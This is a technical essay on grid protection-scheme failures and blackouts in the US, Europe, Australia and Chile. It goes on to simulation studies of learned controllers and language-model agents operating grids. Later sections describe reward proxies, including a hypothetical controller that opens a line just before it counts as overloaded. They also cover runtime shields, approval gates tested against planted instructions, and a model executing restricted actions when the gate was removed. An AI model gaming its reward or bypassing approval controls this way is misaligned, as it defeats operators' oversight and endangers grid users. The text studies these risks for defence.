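Engineers could have run similar simulations before the blackout. Edison had classed its scheme as a "Safety Net", a category that fell under NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme but not under WECC's narrower one. Edison therefore believed it did not have to study the scheme's effect on the wider grid, and it did not submit the scheme to WECC's review committee. It also had not checked the scheme against the turbine controls at San Onofre, so it did not expect the reactors to trip.

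The scheme had never operated before September 8, so nobody could have learned its effects from experience, and without a study they were unknown. That is a reason to study even a device that should almost never act, though giving it less attention makes some sense.

WECC classed the S Line scheme as a "Local Area Protection Scheme", which also exempted it from periodic review. A review might have found that the scheme was out of date. The district had wanted it to protect its only 230/161 kV transformer at El Centro from overload as new power stations connected nearby, and to protect its network if two pieces of equipment failed together at a substation near San Diego. By 2011 the district had added another transformer at El Centro, and changes at the substation near San Diego had dealt with the second concern.

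The scheme stayed in service, and the district now meant it to act before a different El Centro transformer could trip on overload. When the scheme operated, that transformer was carrying 38 percent of its normal rating, and its own relay would not have tripped until 178 percent. The district had given San Diego Gas & Electric the scheme's settings without studying whether they suited the district's transformer protection, and San Diego Gas & Electric checked them only against its own equipment.

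Confusion over how to classify schemes extended beyond the West. In 2013, NERC found that its definition was too unclear for its eight regions to classify schemes consistently. Three of its standards on these schemes, including one on reviewing them, were not enforceable. WECC had widened its own definition three weeks after the blackout, and regulators have since rewritten the review rules.

WECC was also the coordinator responsible for a wide view of the western grid. FERC and NERC concluded that it had been unaware of either scheme's impact. No operator was monitoring the 8,000-amp limit during the event, and those trying to reduce the flow believed they had 30 minutes. WECC agreed to pay a $16 million penalty without admitting or denying a violation. Four other organisations, including Edison and the district, had already agreed to penalties of more than $21 million.

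### Triggers that stand in for the real danger

Both schemes measured something other than the harm they were meant to prevent. The S Line scheme protected a transformer at El Centro, but its relay measured the flow on the S Line from the Imperial Valley substation at the other end. This is simpler than bringing a signal from the transformer, and it works well as long as the power on the line has only one way to go.

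Suppose a line feeds a single transformer rated at 250 MW. A flow of 269 MW on the line overloads the transformer by about 8 percent. If the owner installs an identical transformer in parallel, each carries about half the power, and the same flow loads each to about 54 percent of its rating. The relay is still accurate and would pass any hardware test, but 269 MW no longer indicates an overload.

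Edison's 8,000-amp limit involved the assumption that a current this high for this long made it safer to cut San Diego off than to keep it connected. Which option is safer also depends on the voltage, how much generation would remain on each side, and whether that generation would survive the split.

Engineers have to use some proxy measurements, because a relay can measure only present conditions and the danger is often a future one, such as a transformer overheating in ten minutes. But they can regularly check whether a proxy still predicts the danger.

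Separate ownership made the problem worse, because one company's scheme could set off another's. The district chose its limits with its own transformer in mind, but the generator trip raised a current that Edison's scheme measured. Engineers studying each scheme alone would have missed this interaction. Checking for such interactions quickly becomes more work as the number of schemes grows, since 20 schemes form 190 pairs, and engineers would need to test each pair under many operating conditions.

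### Later cases in Australia and Chile

A similar error separated South Australia from the rest of the eastern Australian grid in 2018. According to AEMO's *Queensland and South Australia system separation on 25 August 2018* (2019), lightning struck a tower carrying both circuits of the main link between Queensland and New South Wales. The southern states lost 870 MW of imports, so their frequency fell. Generators in South Australia raised their output in response, sending more power into Victoria. About six seconds after Queensland separated, a scheme at Heywood substation in Victoria disconnected South Australia.

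Engineers had built the Heywood scheme for a break in the 500 kV lines further east, which could leave a large aluminium smelter connected only to South Australia. The scheme inferred such a break when three conditions occurred together: flow toward Heywood from the east dropped suddenly by more than 280 MW, flow from South Australia rose suddenly by more than 200 MW, and frequency was below 49.7 Hz. The 500 kV lines were intact that day, but South Australia's help to its neighbours met all three conditions. Requiring several conditions at once normally makes a false trip less likely, but it gives little protection if another event can produce all of them.

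A large battery at Hornsdale worked correctly but contributed to the mistake, because the improvement in frequency control had made an older trigger less reliable. The battery's output rises by 100 MW for each 1 Hz fall in frequency, so at 49.14 Hz, the frequency in South Australia just before separation, it would have supplied roughly 86 MW of the extra flow. AEMO warned that larger and faster batteries would make the scheme more likely to cut South Australia off in future.

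The separation cut imports to Victoria and New South Wales by another 170 MW. Less than a second later, frequency in the two states fell below 49 Hz, and relays disconnected 997 MW of demand, mostly at smelters. Frequency had already been close to that threshold, so the separation may not account for all of the load shedding.

In Chile, load shedding relied on the outdated assumption that disconnecting a local line removes only demand. Víctor Velar of the national grid operator described the February 2025 blackout in a presentation, *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025). Work on a communication module tripped both circuits of a 500 kV line carrying 1,800 MW, and the grid split in two. The central and southern part collapsed in about four seconds. Load shedding there partly failed because of small generators on local networks. A relay that opens a local line is meant to remove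 demand, but it also removes the output of any solar plants connected to that line. Another 1,450 MW of generation disconnected earlier than expected.

In simulations by the operator and by Chilean universities, the central and southern part of the grid survived when load shedding and generator protection worked properly. Velar emphasized failures by the companies that own the equipment. Chile's electricity regulator has brought charges against the operator's board and eight power companies, so responsibility is still in dispute.

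### The comparison with learned controllers

Designers of a learned controller also train it on a stand-in for its purpose. "Keep the region supplied" is too vague to train on, so they reward the controller for something a simulator can calculate, such as keeping the number of overloaded lines low. As with the S Line scheme, this measure may match the purpose under the conditions the designers had in mind but stop matching it when someone adds a transformer or a battery. The measure also leaves out anything the simulator doesn't cover, so a controller trained on a simulation of only the district's network would receive no penalty for overloading the lines at San Onofre.

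The comparison with AI agents is weaker for how the error arises. The S Line scheme had one measurement, two limits and two actions, all chosen by people, and it became harmful largely because the grid around it changed. An AI agent can learn in training to raise its score in ways that defeat the purpose, even if the grid is exactly as modelled. For example, a controller rewarded for having few overloaded lines might learn to open a line just before it counted as overloaded. The 2011 blackout offers no evidence about how often this happens.

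A scheme's trigger acts during an emergency, whereas a training objective shapes an AI controller beforehand. Engineers cannot tell from the objective what the finished controller will do, so they would have to test it, and include the actions of neighbouring schemes in those tests.

A learned controller could do better in some ways. If it received measurements from both El Centro and San Onofre, it could respond to the transformer's actual load and account for the current further away. Its owner could also retrain it after adding a transformer. These advantages would depend on companies sharing data about their equipment and on someone noticing that the grid had changed, both of which were missing in 2011.

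## Dispatch and monitoring software acting on wrong data

The two schemes in the 2011 blackout measured currents and flows accurately, and the harm came from what engineers had set them to do. Generation control, dispatch and alarm software depends on readings from many distant substations, and it can keep running when those readings are old, missing or wrong. This happened in Ohio before the 2003 cascade and across continental Europe in January 2019. In South Australia in 2017, load-shedding software without up-to-date readings disconnected about three times as much demand as the grid operator had ordered.

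### From measurement to dispatch and alarms

Devices at substations and power stations measure voltage and power flow and record whether each breaker is open or closed. A central computer collects the readings every few seconds or every few minutes, depending on the system. Operators use this same system, called SCADA, to send commands such as opening a breaker.

The readings cover only part of the grid and contain errors, so a state estimator combines them with a model of how the equipment is connected. In the usual method, it calculates the set of voltages *x* that minimizes

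*J*(*x*) = Σ (*z<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>i</sub>*(*x*))² / *σ<sub>i</sub>*²

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is a reading, *h<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the value the model predicts for it, and *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the instrument's typical error. A single bad reading usually stands out because it disagrees with many good ones. A mistake in the model can do more damage. If the model includes a line that has tripped, no set of voltages will fit the readings around it, and the software may find no solution.

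Contingency analysis starts from the estimate and runs the N-1 simulations. Dispatch software applies the resulting limits when it calculates each generator's target. A separate alarm program alerts operators when a reading crosses a preset limit or a breaker changes position.

These programs do not always use the same data. Automatic generation control generally reads the flows on tie lines, which connect an area to its neighbours, without waiting for the state estimator. It can therefore act on wrong data even when the estimator's results are correct.

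### A frozen reading in the area control error

Automatic generation control works from the area control error introduced earlier:

ACE = (NI<sub>A</sub> − NI<sub>S</sub>) − 10*B*(F<sub>A</sub> − F<sub>S</sub>)

The first term compares the area's actual and scheduled net exports, counting imports as negative. The second, scaled by *B*, adjusts for frequency.

Suppose an area with a *B* of −50 has arranged to import 500 MW. One of its generators fails, so it now imports 800 MW. The first term is −800 − (−500), or −300 MW. The second term is much smaller because the whole interconnected grid shares the shortage. *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019), from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, puts the continental grid's combined response at about 27,000 MW per hertz. At that rate, a 300 MW shortage lowers frequency by about 0.011 Hz, which adds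 −6 MW. The ACE is −306 MW, and the software raises generation to correct it.

If the tie-line reading had frozen at the scheduled 500 MW before the generator failed, the first term would be zero and the ACE would be −6 MW, about 2 percent of its true value. The operators' screens would show an area almost in balance.

The neighbouring areas' software would not make up the shortage. The neighbours' governors respond to the low frequency, so each neighbour exports a little more than scheduled, but the frequency term in its area control error offsets the extra export. The formula is meant to leave the correction to the area that caused the shortage, which here is the area with the frozen reading.

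### Ohio before the cascade

On August 14, 2003, monitoring software failed at both FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), the coordinator responsible for monitoring the wider region. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced MISO's trouble to 12:15, when its state estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch. The model did not show that a 230 kV line was out of service because MISO had not yet set up the automatic link that would have updated the line's status.

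An analyst corrected the line's status and had a good solution by 13:00. While investigating, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator then failed again because another line, Stuart-Atlanta, had tripped at 14:02 and its status had no automatic link either. A MISO operator mistakenly said the line was in service, and an engineer spent another 20 minutes looking for a solution on that basis. MISO then called the neighbouring coordinator and learned the line had tripped. The estimator and contingency analysis were fully back in automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the zone 3 trip that began the cascade.

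The loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. It contributed to the blackout only because MISO's model had the wrong status for the line.

FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The server running it failed at 14:41. All the server's software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Both failures triggered automatic pages to the computer support staff, who did not tell the control room. The support staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected process running. But the alarm program was still frozen, and the staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

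FirstEnergy had not set up an alarm for the failure of the alarm system. Charts on the control room wall kept scrolling with their pens fixed at the last valid measurement, and the Task Force found no sign that any operator noticed. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power (AEP), called about a 345 kV line that had tripped and reconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Three 345 kV lines had failed by the time an operator told the support staff about the missing alarms at 15:42.

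The rest of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting mostly valid data and sending it to MISO and AEP. Operators who knew the alarms had failed could have searched their screens by hand, but this would have been slow, especially while the screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of one to three. MISO also received signals that FirstEnergy's breakers had opened, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and they missed the signals.

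Working software would not necessarily have prevented the cascade. AEP's contingency analysis identified a dangerous overload at about 15:33, and AEP asked for power transfers to be cut. The cut was so large that the coordinator had not yet made it when the line at risk tripped eight minutes later. But an earlier warning was possible. In the Task Force's simulations, FirstEnergy's grid was no longer N-1 secure after it lost a line at 15:05, an hour before the cascade. FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis, and its operators did not know they had lost the line.

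### Forty-four hours of wrong data in Europe

At 13:25 on January 9, 2019, a telecommunication link failed between an Austrian substation and one belonging to TenneT, a German grid operator. The readings for four tie lines froze in TenneT's generation control at a total export of 723 MW. German wind power then fell from 34,000 MW to 4,000 MW, and the real flow on the four lines reversed to an import of up to 330 MW, so the frozen reading was wrong by about 1,000 MW. The software calculated a false surplus and lowered generation until the area control error (ACE) looked normal, which left the area short of power.

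The effect on frequency follows from adding up every area's ACE. One area's export is another's import, so the actual exchanges sum to zero, and so do the scheduled ones. Only the frequency terms remain:

Σ ACE = *K*(F<sub>A</sub> − F<sub>S</sub>)

*K* is the combined response of all areas, about 27,000 MW per hertz. If every area brings its calculated ACE to zero, but one overstates its exports by *E*, frequency settles *E*/*K* below its target. An error of 1,000 MW therefore lowers frequency by about 0.037 Hz. ENTSO-E reported a lasting deviation of 0.03 Hz on average and about 0.06 Hz on the evening of January 10, so other imbalances probably contributed that evening.

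A fall of 0.06 Hz is harmless by itself, but it uses some of the reserves. Europe's fastest reserves total about 3,000 MW and reach full output at a deviation of 0.2 Hz, so at 0.06 Hz about 900 MW was already in use. Frequency also dips on most evenings when power contracts switch on the hour and many generators change their output at the same time. At 21:02 on January 10 this dip added to the lasting deviation, and frequency fell to 49.808 Hz, the largest deviation since 2006. An automatic scheme in France disconnected 1,700 MW of industrial demand within 30 seconds, and frequency recovered. Almost all the fast reserves had been in use, and ENTSO-E concluded that the grid could not have withstood another large disturbance then without disconnecting more customers.

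Two coordinating operators had noticed the low frequency 11 hours before this, but it took nearly a day to find the cause.

| Time | Check | Result | Why the error remained, or how it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 11:00 to 15:30 | The coordinators add up the ACE values of all areas | A positive total, which contradicts the low frequency | The total shows that some input is wrong, but not which one |
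| January 10, 17:00 | TenneT compares the two readings that its generation control uses for each line | They match | Both are copies of one frozen reading |
| January 10, 23:00 | TenneT compares tie-line flows with its neighbours by telephone | They match | TenneT reads out correct values from another measuring point |
| January 11, 08:00 to 09:37 | TenneT compares generation control's inputs with its own load-flow values | They differ | TenneT finds and corrects the error |

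TenneT's state estimator had correct values for these lines throughout. The company's engineers had intended generation control to have a second reading in case the first failed, but somewhere along the path a single value had been split to supply both readings.

The industry disagreed about how much the frozen readings mattered. In an early statement, *Frequency drop in Continental Europe* (2019), ENTSO-E said the measurement error could not explain the drop on January 10. The later inquiry blamed both the error and the hourly dip, but its recommendations put more emphasis on the dip. Eurelectric (2019), the association of Europe's electricity industry, objected that the frozen readings were the actual cause. Both sides had an interest in the answer, because grid operators had made the measurement error and Eurelectric's members would have to change their trading or generation to reduce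 the dips. The lasting deviation was roughly 0.06 Hz of the 0.192 Hz total, so the dip contributed more. But such dips occur daily, and this one became an emergency for French industry because of the error.

### Excess load shedding in South Australia

South Australia was short of power on February 8, 2017, partly because of inaccurate forecasts. Temperatures in Adelaide reached 42°C, and demand was as much as 312 MW above the forecast made four hours earlier, according to the Australian Energy Regulator's *Electricity spot prices above $5000/MWh* (2017). Wind generation was also lower than forecast. An idle generating unit could have helped, but it needed about four hours' notice. The regulator thought better forecasts would probably have revealed the shortage earlier and left more options. It also said AEMO, the grid operator, did not appear to have checked the forecasts against events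 closely enough to correct them.

At 17:25, flow on one of the two links from Victoria exceeded its limit by more than 100 MW. AEMO's *System Event Report South Australia, 8 February 2017* (2017) explains that the limit protected western Victoria from a voltage collapse if another line failed. AEMO found no generator that could start in time, and at 18:03 it ordered 100 MW of load shedding. SA Power Networks, which runs the local network, disconnected about 300 MW.

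The AER attributed the excess to an error in the company's load-shedding software. Energy Networks Australia's *South Australian Select Committee's State-Wide Electricity Blackout and Subsequent Power Outages Inquiry* (2017), a submission from the network companies' industry body, reports that the software was not providing real-time data on how much load it had shed, and about 90,000 customers lost power instead of 30,000. In The New Daily's *SA load shedding was excessive* (2017), the company says its controllers noticed that more load was going off than the 86 MW on their system. One of them confirmed the excess with the transmission company, and their company then asked for permission to reconnect customers, who were without power for 31 minutes on average.

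A late reading can cause this kind of error even if the measurement was accurate. Suppose a program disconnects 50 MW every 20 seconds until its reading reaches 100 MW, and the reading is always 90 seconds old. The program has disconnected 100 MW after 20 seconds, but the reading doesn't show this until 110 seconds, by which time 300 MW is off. SA Power Networks' software may have worked differently, but any program that repeats an action until a measurement changes can overshoot in this way if the measurement is late.

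### How dispatch errors contribute to blackouts

None of these errors started a cascade. In 2003, FirstEnergy lost automatic generation control twice, for 14 and 13 minutes, and the Task Force found no apparent effect on the blackout. The alarm and estimator failures mattered much more because they left people unaware that they needed to act. In Europe, generation control caused a shortage, but the shortage grew over hours and reserves covered it. The South Australian forecasts left the grid insecure for 50 minutes. The excess load shedding harmed customers but did not endanger the rest of the grid.

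Dispatch and generation control are less likely than relays to start a cascade because they change generators' output over minutes and cannot open lines, but they can remove the margin that would stop one. In the earlier example of three lines rated at 400 MW each, the secure limit falls from 800 MW to 400 MW once a line has tripped. Dispatch software whose model still includes that line would still allow 800 MW. At that flow, the two remaining lines would each carry their rated 400 MW, so no overload alarm would sound, but the loss of either would put 800 MW on the other.

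Three incidents are too few to rule out a dispatch error starting a cascade, and a larger error might overload lines directly. But the incidents suggest that operators should judge such software by how much margin the grid has left while the software is wrong, as well as by the immediate damage it does.

### Silent failures

When a failure is visible, such as a blank screen, operators telephone their neighbours, check readings by hand or reduce power flows as a precaution. They keep working normally during a silent failure because they have no reason to doubt their information. A silent failure can also lead them to reject correct information, as when FirstEnergy's operator dismissed AEP's call. It lasts longer too, because nobody starts a repair until someone notices the fault. TenneT needed less than two hours to correct its readings once it compared the right values, but they had been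 wrong for more than 42 hours by then.

A heartbeat is a signal that a device or program sends at regular intervals, so that a missing signal raises an alarm. TenneT's readings had no heartbeat because the substation equipment sent a value only when it changed, so a broken link looked the same as a steady flow. Regular time-stamped messages would have distinguished the two.

The heartbeat has to test the function people rely on. At FirstEnergy after 15:08, a signal showing that the server was running would have falsely reassured the operators. A better test would send an artificial alarm through the whole program every minute and have a separate computer warn the operators if that alarm did not come out.

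Data-quality flags mark a reading as missing, old or doubtful, so that software and people can treat it differently from a good one. NERC's *BAL-005-1*, a North American standard, requires operators to have flags for missing or invalid data in the ACE. It also requires frequency meters to be available 99.95 percent of the year, which allows a little over four hours of outage. A flag helps only if something detects the problem, and a frozen value can look valid. Blanks and zeros can also mislead. The AER's *Quarterly Compliance Report* (2017) describes two Australian forecasting processes in which generators report fuel limits. In the short-term process, a zero or a blank means that fuel does not limit the generator, but in the medium-term process, a zero means that the generator has no fuel.

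Independent readings can reveal errors that flags miss. ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* (2021) lists measures that European operators adopted after 2019. The first and second readings for a tie line must come from different sources over different communication paths. Software compares readings with the state estimate and checks that the flows into and out of a substation add up to zero. An alarm also warns operators when a reading changes by less than a set amount over a period such as one minute. It needs careful tuning because a steady flow can trigger it, and operators who receive many false alarms may start to ignore them.

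European operators also added an alarm that needs no tie-line readings. A clock that counts 50 cycles as one second runs slow when frequency is low, and the alarm sounds if such a clock drifts by six seconds within four hours. That takes an average frequency deviation of about 0.021 Hz, which corresponds to a lasting error of roughly 600 MW. The alarm would probably have sounded before anyone noticed the deviation in 2019, but a frozen reading wrong by 300 MW would not trigger it. Long-lasting deviations have continued, and ENTSO-E named them as the reason continental Europe missed its frequency-quality target in 2023. They can have causes other than bad measurements, so the missed target does not show that these checks failed.

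AI agents could make some of these comparisons faster than people do. On the morning of January 10, the data already showed a conflict between low frequency and a positive total ACE, and software with access to every operator's readings could have compared each tie line from both ends within seconds. A language-model agent might also have connected AEP's telephone call with the absence of alarms at FirstEnergy. But an agent that received only FirstEnergy's alarm list would have seen it empty, and one trained mostly on working systems might well have concluded that the grid was normal. A second AI system checking the first would not help if both relied on the same frozen reading.

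## Learned controllers and language-model agents tested on grids

The blackout inquiries examined devices that had run for years on real grids. The evidence on learned controllers and language-model agents is newer and comes almost entirely from simulation. Researchers have built systems that switch lines, plan remedies and check each other's commands, but none of these systems operated live equipment in the tests described here.

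### How much authority the systems hold

An advisory system gives its results to a person, who decides what to do with them. A system that acts after approval can prepare a command but cannot send it until a person agrees. In closed-loop control, the system measures, decides and acts without human approval, as relays and automatic generation control already do.

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory that only advises engineers, answering their questions by running grid simulations. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) presents a control-room assistant that needs approval to use three of its nine tools, although those three only start a simulation or a forecast. Closed-loop control has so far run only in simulators. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime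 Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), a trained controller opens lines on a simulated grid. In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents switch lines, use batteries and disconnect customers on a copy of a grid model.

Authority also depends on what a system can do. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) separates the range of a system's actions from its power to commit to them, and also considers its speed and how people can override it. Automatic generation control acts without approval, but it can only adjust generators. An agent with permission to open any line could do far more harm with a single command.

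Work at grid organisations such as NERC and the Electric Power Research Institute is at an earlier stage than the researchers' work. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) found that most evaluations of grid agents used benchmark grids, prepared simulations, recorded disturbances or utilities' analysis questions. Two of the systems they reviewed came closer to practice, although their tasks did not involve operating equipment. PowerChain ran analyses on real utility data, and DrAgent diagnosed faults from disturbance records.

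### State, action and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, normally in a simulator. At each step the controller receives the grid's state and chooses an action, and the simulator returns a number called the reward. The state usually includes the output of each generator, the demand at each location, which lines are connected, and the loading of each line (*ρ*), which is its flow divided by its rating. The next state depends on the current state, the action, and disturbances such as lightning strikes.

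One kind of action is redispatch, which raises one generator's output and lowers another's. If 900 MW flows into a city, raising output inside the city by 100 MW and lowering it outside by the same amount cuts the flow to 800 MW.

Another kind is switching, which changes which paths the power can take. Suppose 300 MW flows between two substations over a weak line rated at 100 MW and a strong line rated at 400 MW. The weak line has half the impedance of the strong one, so it carries 200 MW, twice its rating, while the strong line carries 100 MW. Opening the weak line moves all 300 MW to the strong line, loading it to 75 percent of its rating. Human operators use switching too, but a large grid has so many possible switching combinations that they cannot study them all.

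Training adjusts the controller to make the expected total of future rewards as large as possible:

*J* = E[Σ *γ<sup>t</sup>* *r<sub>t</sub>*]

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, and *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If *γ* is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its value. A typical reward penalizes overloads and gives credit for each step the grid survives.

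In the two-line example, such a reward would favour opening the weak line, because that removes the overload. But all the power would then flow through the strong line, and losing that line would cut the connection completely. The N-1 rule exists to prevent this dependence on a single line. Training on present overloads does not directly reward a controller for following the rule, although the controller may learn some caution if the simulator often removes lines.

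RTE, France's transmission operator, started the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to encourage work on learned controllers. Entrants' programs had to keep a simulated grid running as demand changed and lines failed. The competitions use Grid2Op, an open simulator that many researchers have since adopted. According to Malik, learned controllers did well there in normal conditions, but they usually needed long training on one grid and often failed after rare disturbances.

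### A learned policy with a runtime shield

Malik tried to fix this weakness by adding a shield, a separate program that tests each proposed action while the controller is running. The shield uses a fixed rule, not a learned one. It simulates the action one step ahead, and if any line would be loaded above 98 percent of its rating, it blocks the action and the controller does nothing in that step.

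The controller has two levels. A trained policy chooses from a short list of switching actions, and a lower level checks the choice and carries it out. The study's general description includes redispatch and reconnecting lines, but according to its appendix, the only actions tested were doing nothing and opening a single line. Malik trained the policy on a small grid with 14 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) and then used it on a larger grid without retraining.

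The baselines removed the hierarchy, the shield or both. A "flat" policy chooses actions directly. An episode could last at most 200 steps, or about 17 hours at the simulator's usual five minutes per step.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, forced line outage | Flat policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Small grid, forced line outage | Shield without hierarchy | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
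| Small grid, forced line outage | Hierarchy and shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Flat policy | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Shield without hierarchy | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Hierarchy without shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Hierarchy and shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After a forced outage, the shield alone tripled the flat policy's survival time, but peak loading still averaged 114 percent, well above the shield's limit. A veto replaces a bad action with no action, which cannot relieve an overload that the outage has already caused. The combined controller survived all 20 episodes and needed a veto only once in every four.

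Results on the larger grid support the design much less strongly. The flat policy also survived all 200 steps there, and its peak loading was only one percentage point higher. Malik does not mention forced outages in this test, so the flat policy may not have faced the conditions under which it failed on the small grid. The size of the larger grid is also unclear, because the study gives 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another, and connecting 118 buses takes at least 117 branches.

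In normal conditions on the small grid, a random policy behind the shield lasted 102 steps, compared with 164 for the unshielded flat policy. Blocking dangerous actions is therefore not enough if the policy doesn't also choose useful ones. The shield made its predictions with the same simulator that served as the grid, an advantage no control room has. Because it checks only the flows one step ahead, it would also approve opening the weak line in the earlier example.

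### Proposing, computing and deciding

Language models make arithmetic mistakes and sometimes invent figures, so developers of grid agents usually leave the calculations to conventional software. If an engineer asks whether a line can be taken out for repair, for example, the agent turns the question into a structured request that names the simulation, the line and the hour. A solver calculates the flows, and a safety gate compares them with the limits. If the request involves an action, the gate or a person then approves or blocks it.

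Many systems have only part of this arrangement. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) rates GridMind's verification as implicit and Grid-Agent's as partial. It also lists a system in which the language model predicts the power flows without a solver.

GridMind uses one agent to find the cheapest safe dispatch and another to analyze contingencies. Jin and colleagues tested it with six language models, and all of them solved the dispatch problem for a standard 118-bus grid every time. When asked to name the five most critical lines, five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137 percent, while GPT-5 Mini gave a slightly different list and 165 percent. Jin and colleagues attributed the difference to the models' training but had no reference answer. Simulating the loss of each line in turn takes little computing on a grid of this size, so they could have checked whether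 GPT-5 Mini was wrong or the other five had missed a more serious overload.

A sample conversation shows another limit of relying on a solver. The agent reported a successful solution with 3,868 MW of generation for 4,242 MW of demand. Generation must cover demand and losses, so these figures cannot describe a working grid. The agent pointed out the 374 MW gap and suggested ways to check it, but it also called the convergence good and reported no violations. Software that read only the word "converged" would miss the warning, though an engineer reading the whole answer would probably notice it.

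Grid-Agent goes further and searches for remedies. A planning agent proposes several actions, another program applies them to a simulated copy of the grid, and a validating agent checks the result. If the plan has not helped, the software restores the earlier state and the planner tries again. Zhang and colleagues tested six models on networks of 14 to 69 buses, with up to 29 simultaneous violations of voltage or line limits. Four models solved every scenario, but the two smallest solved only 63 and 44 percent. The fastest model took less than six seconds on average, and the best models resolved nearly three violations per action.

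Some of this success would not carry over to a control room. The agents could choose where to place a battery, but planners make that decision months or years ahead, not operators in an emergency. The software can restore a simulation exactly, but reconnecting a real line does not bring back a generator that tripped in the meantime. Zhang and colleagues call the work an exploration. They compared the language models with one another and left a comparison with conventional optimization for later.

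### Benchmarks for engineering work

Finding a remedy is easier when the problem is already known. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the most dangerous pairs of outages on a 39-bus grid. With 46 branches that might fail, there are 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 pairs. Each agent could simulate 80 pairs and had to submit 20.

A simple script that simulated the pairs with the most heavily loaded branches found 52 percent of the 20 worst pairs, while random choice found 8 percent. GPT-5.5, the best of four language models, averaged 30 percent, and its results varied widely between operating conditions. It could have matched the script, because the agents also had the ranking tool the script used. GPT-5.5 did better at finding a single severe case, and the worst pair it simulated was, on average, 96 percent as severe as the true worst.

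Other models had trouble following the procedure. Command-R simulated some severe pairs but submitted a final report for only one of the eight grid conditions. None of the language models tried to reduce the danger, although they had a redispatch tool. A scripted agent that used redispatch cut the average severity of the 20 worst pairs by about 8 percent.

Agents did better on a repair task in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026). The task gave them a faulty computer model of a solar plant with its control gains set far too high. The model failed all eight required tests, and in a low-voltage ride-through test the simulated plant stopped delivering power for about 19 seconds. Agents could change only four gains and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 repaired the model in all ten runs, usually with one change, and Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

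In the same benchmark, agents had to rank ten short circuits by severity, simulate the three worst and test remedies. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 completed this work in every run, while a small Qwen model never did. A run counted as complete if the agent finished each stage within the rules, so a 100 percent completion rate does not mean the rankings were correct.

The feedback available to the agents may explain part of the difference between the tasks. In the repair task, eight tests showed the agent after each change whether it had succeeded. In the search for outage pairs, the agent got no signal when it missed a dangerous pair. *PowerBench* (2026) found a related weakness in work with equipment data. Several leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions that spanned several, often after they had retrieved the evidence they needed. This weakness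 matters for grid work because cascades depend on interactions between devices. However, these scores may soon be out of date, since developers release stronger models every few months.

### Enforcing approval outside the model

A language model may fail to follow an instruction to ask for permission, so the control-room assistant enforces approval with ordinary software. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos connected the assistant to a model of the Greek transmission network under four rules. The agent can use only listed tools, it has a limited number of steps, it needs approval for the three restricted tools, and the software inserts every number in its answers directly from stored results.

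When the agent proposes a restricted action, the software creates a token for that exact action and its details. An operator has to confirm it, within five minutes by default, and the token works only once. The agent therefore cannot use approval for one simulation to start another.

The rules held in all 1,416 runs with four language models, including runs where the input contained planted instructions or claims of authority. With no violations in *n* runs, the lower 95 percent confidence bound on the compliance rate is 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is 99.79 percent here. Enforcement added 12 to 16 milliseconds to requests that took about two seconds, so the delay is not a reason to reject this kind of gate.

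Without the rules, the same model carried out all 45 restricted requests unapproved. The researchers had also removed the approval step, so the model had nothing to bypass. The result shows that the model did not refuse restricted actions on its own when a user asked for them.

An approved action can also be wrong. In three of the 60 ordinary approval runs in the main test, the agent proposed simulating the loss of one line when the user had asked for two. The software correctly held each proposal for approval. A test program played the operator and approved proposals automatically, so the experiment does not show whether a person would have noticed the missing line. Mylonas and colleagues also recorded 11 cases in which the agent chose the wrong data or details, such as a forecast of generation instead of demand. The numbers were genuine and correctly labelled, but they were not what the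 user had asked for. The researchers plan to study whether operators catch such mistakes.

### TwinGridShield and the limits of its model

The Greek assistant's approval rule checks permission, not whether an action would overload a line. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, designed a gate that predicts each command's physical effect before releasing it. The rule can be written as

*G*(*x*, *a*) = 1 if command *a* is valid and *f̂*(*x*, *a*) is in *S*; otherwise *G*(*x*, *a*) = 0

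Here *x* is the estimated state of the grid, *f̂* is the model that predicts the state after the command, and *S* is the set of safe states. In a safe state, the grid remains connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and load shedding stays below set totals. The gate releases a command only if *G* is 1. Otherwise it withholds the command, lists the limits that the command would break, and refers the case to a person or a separately certified controller.

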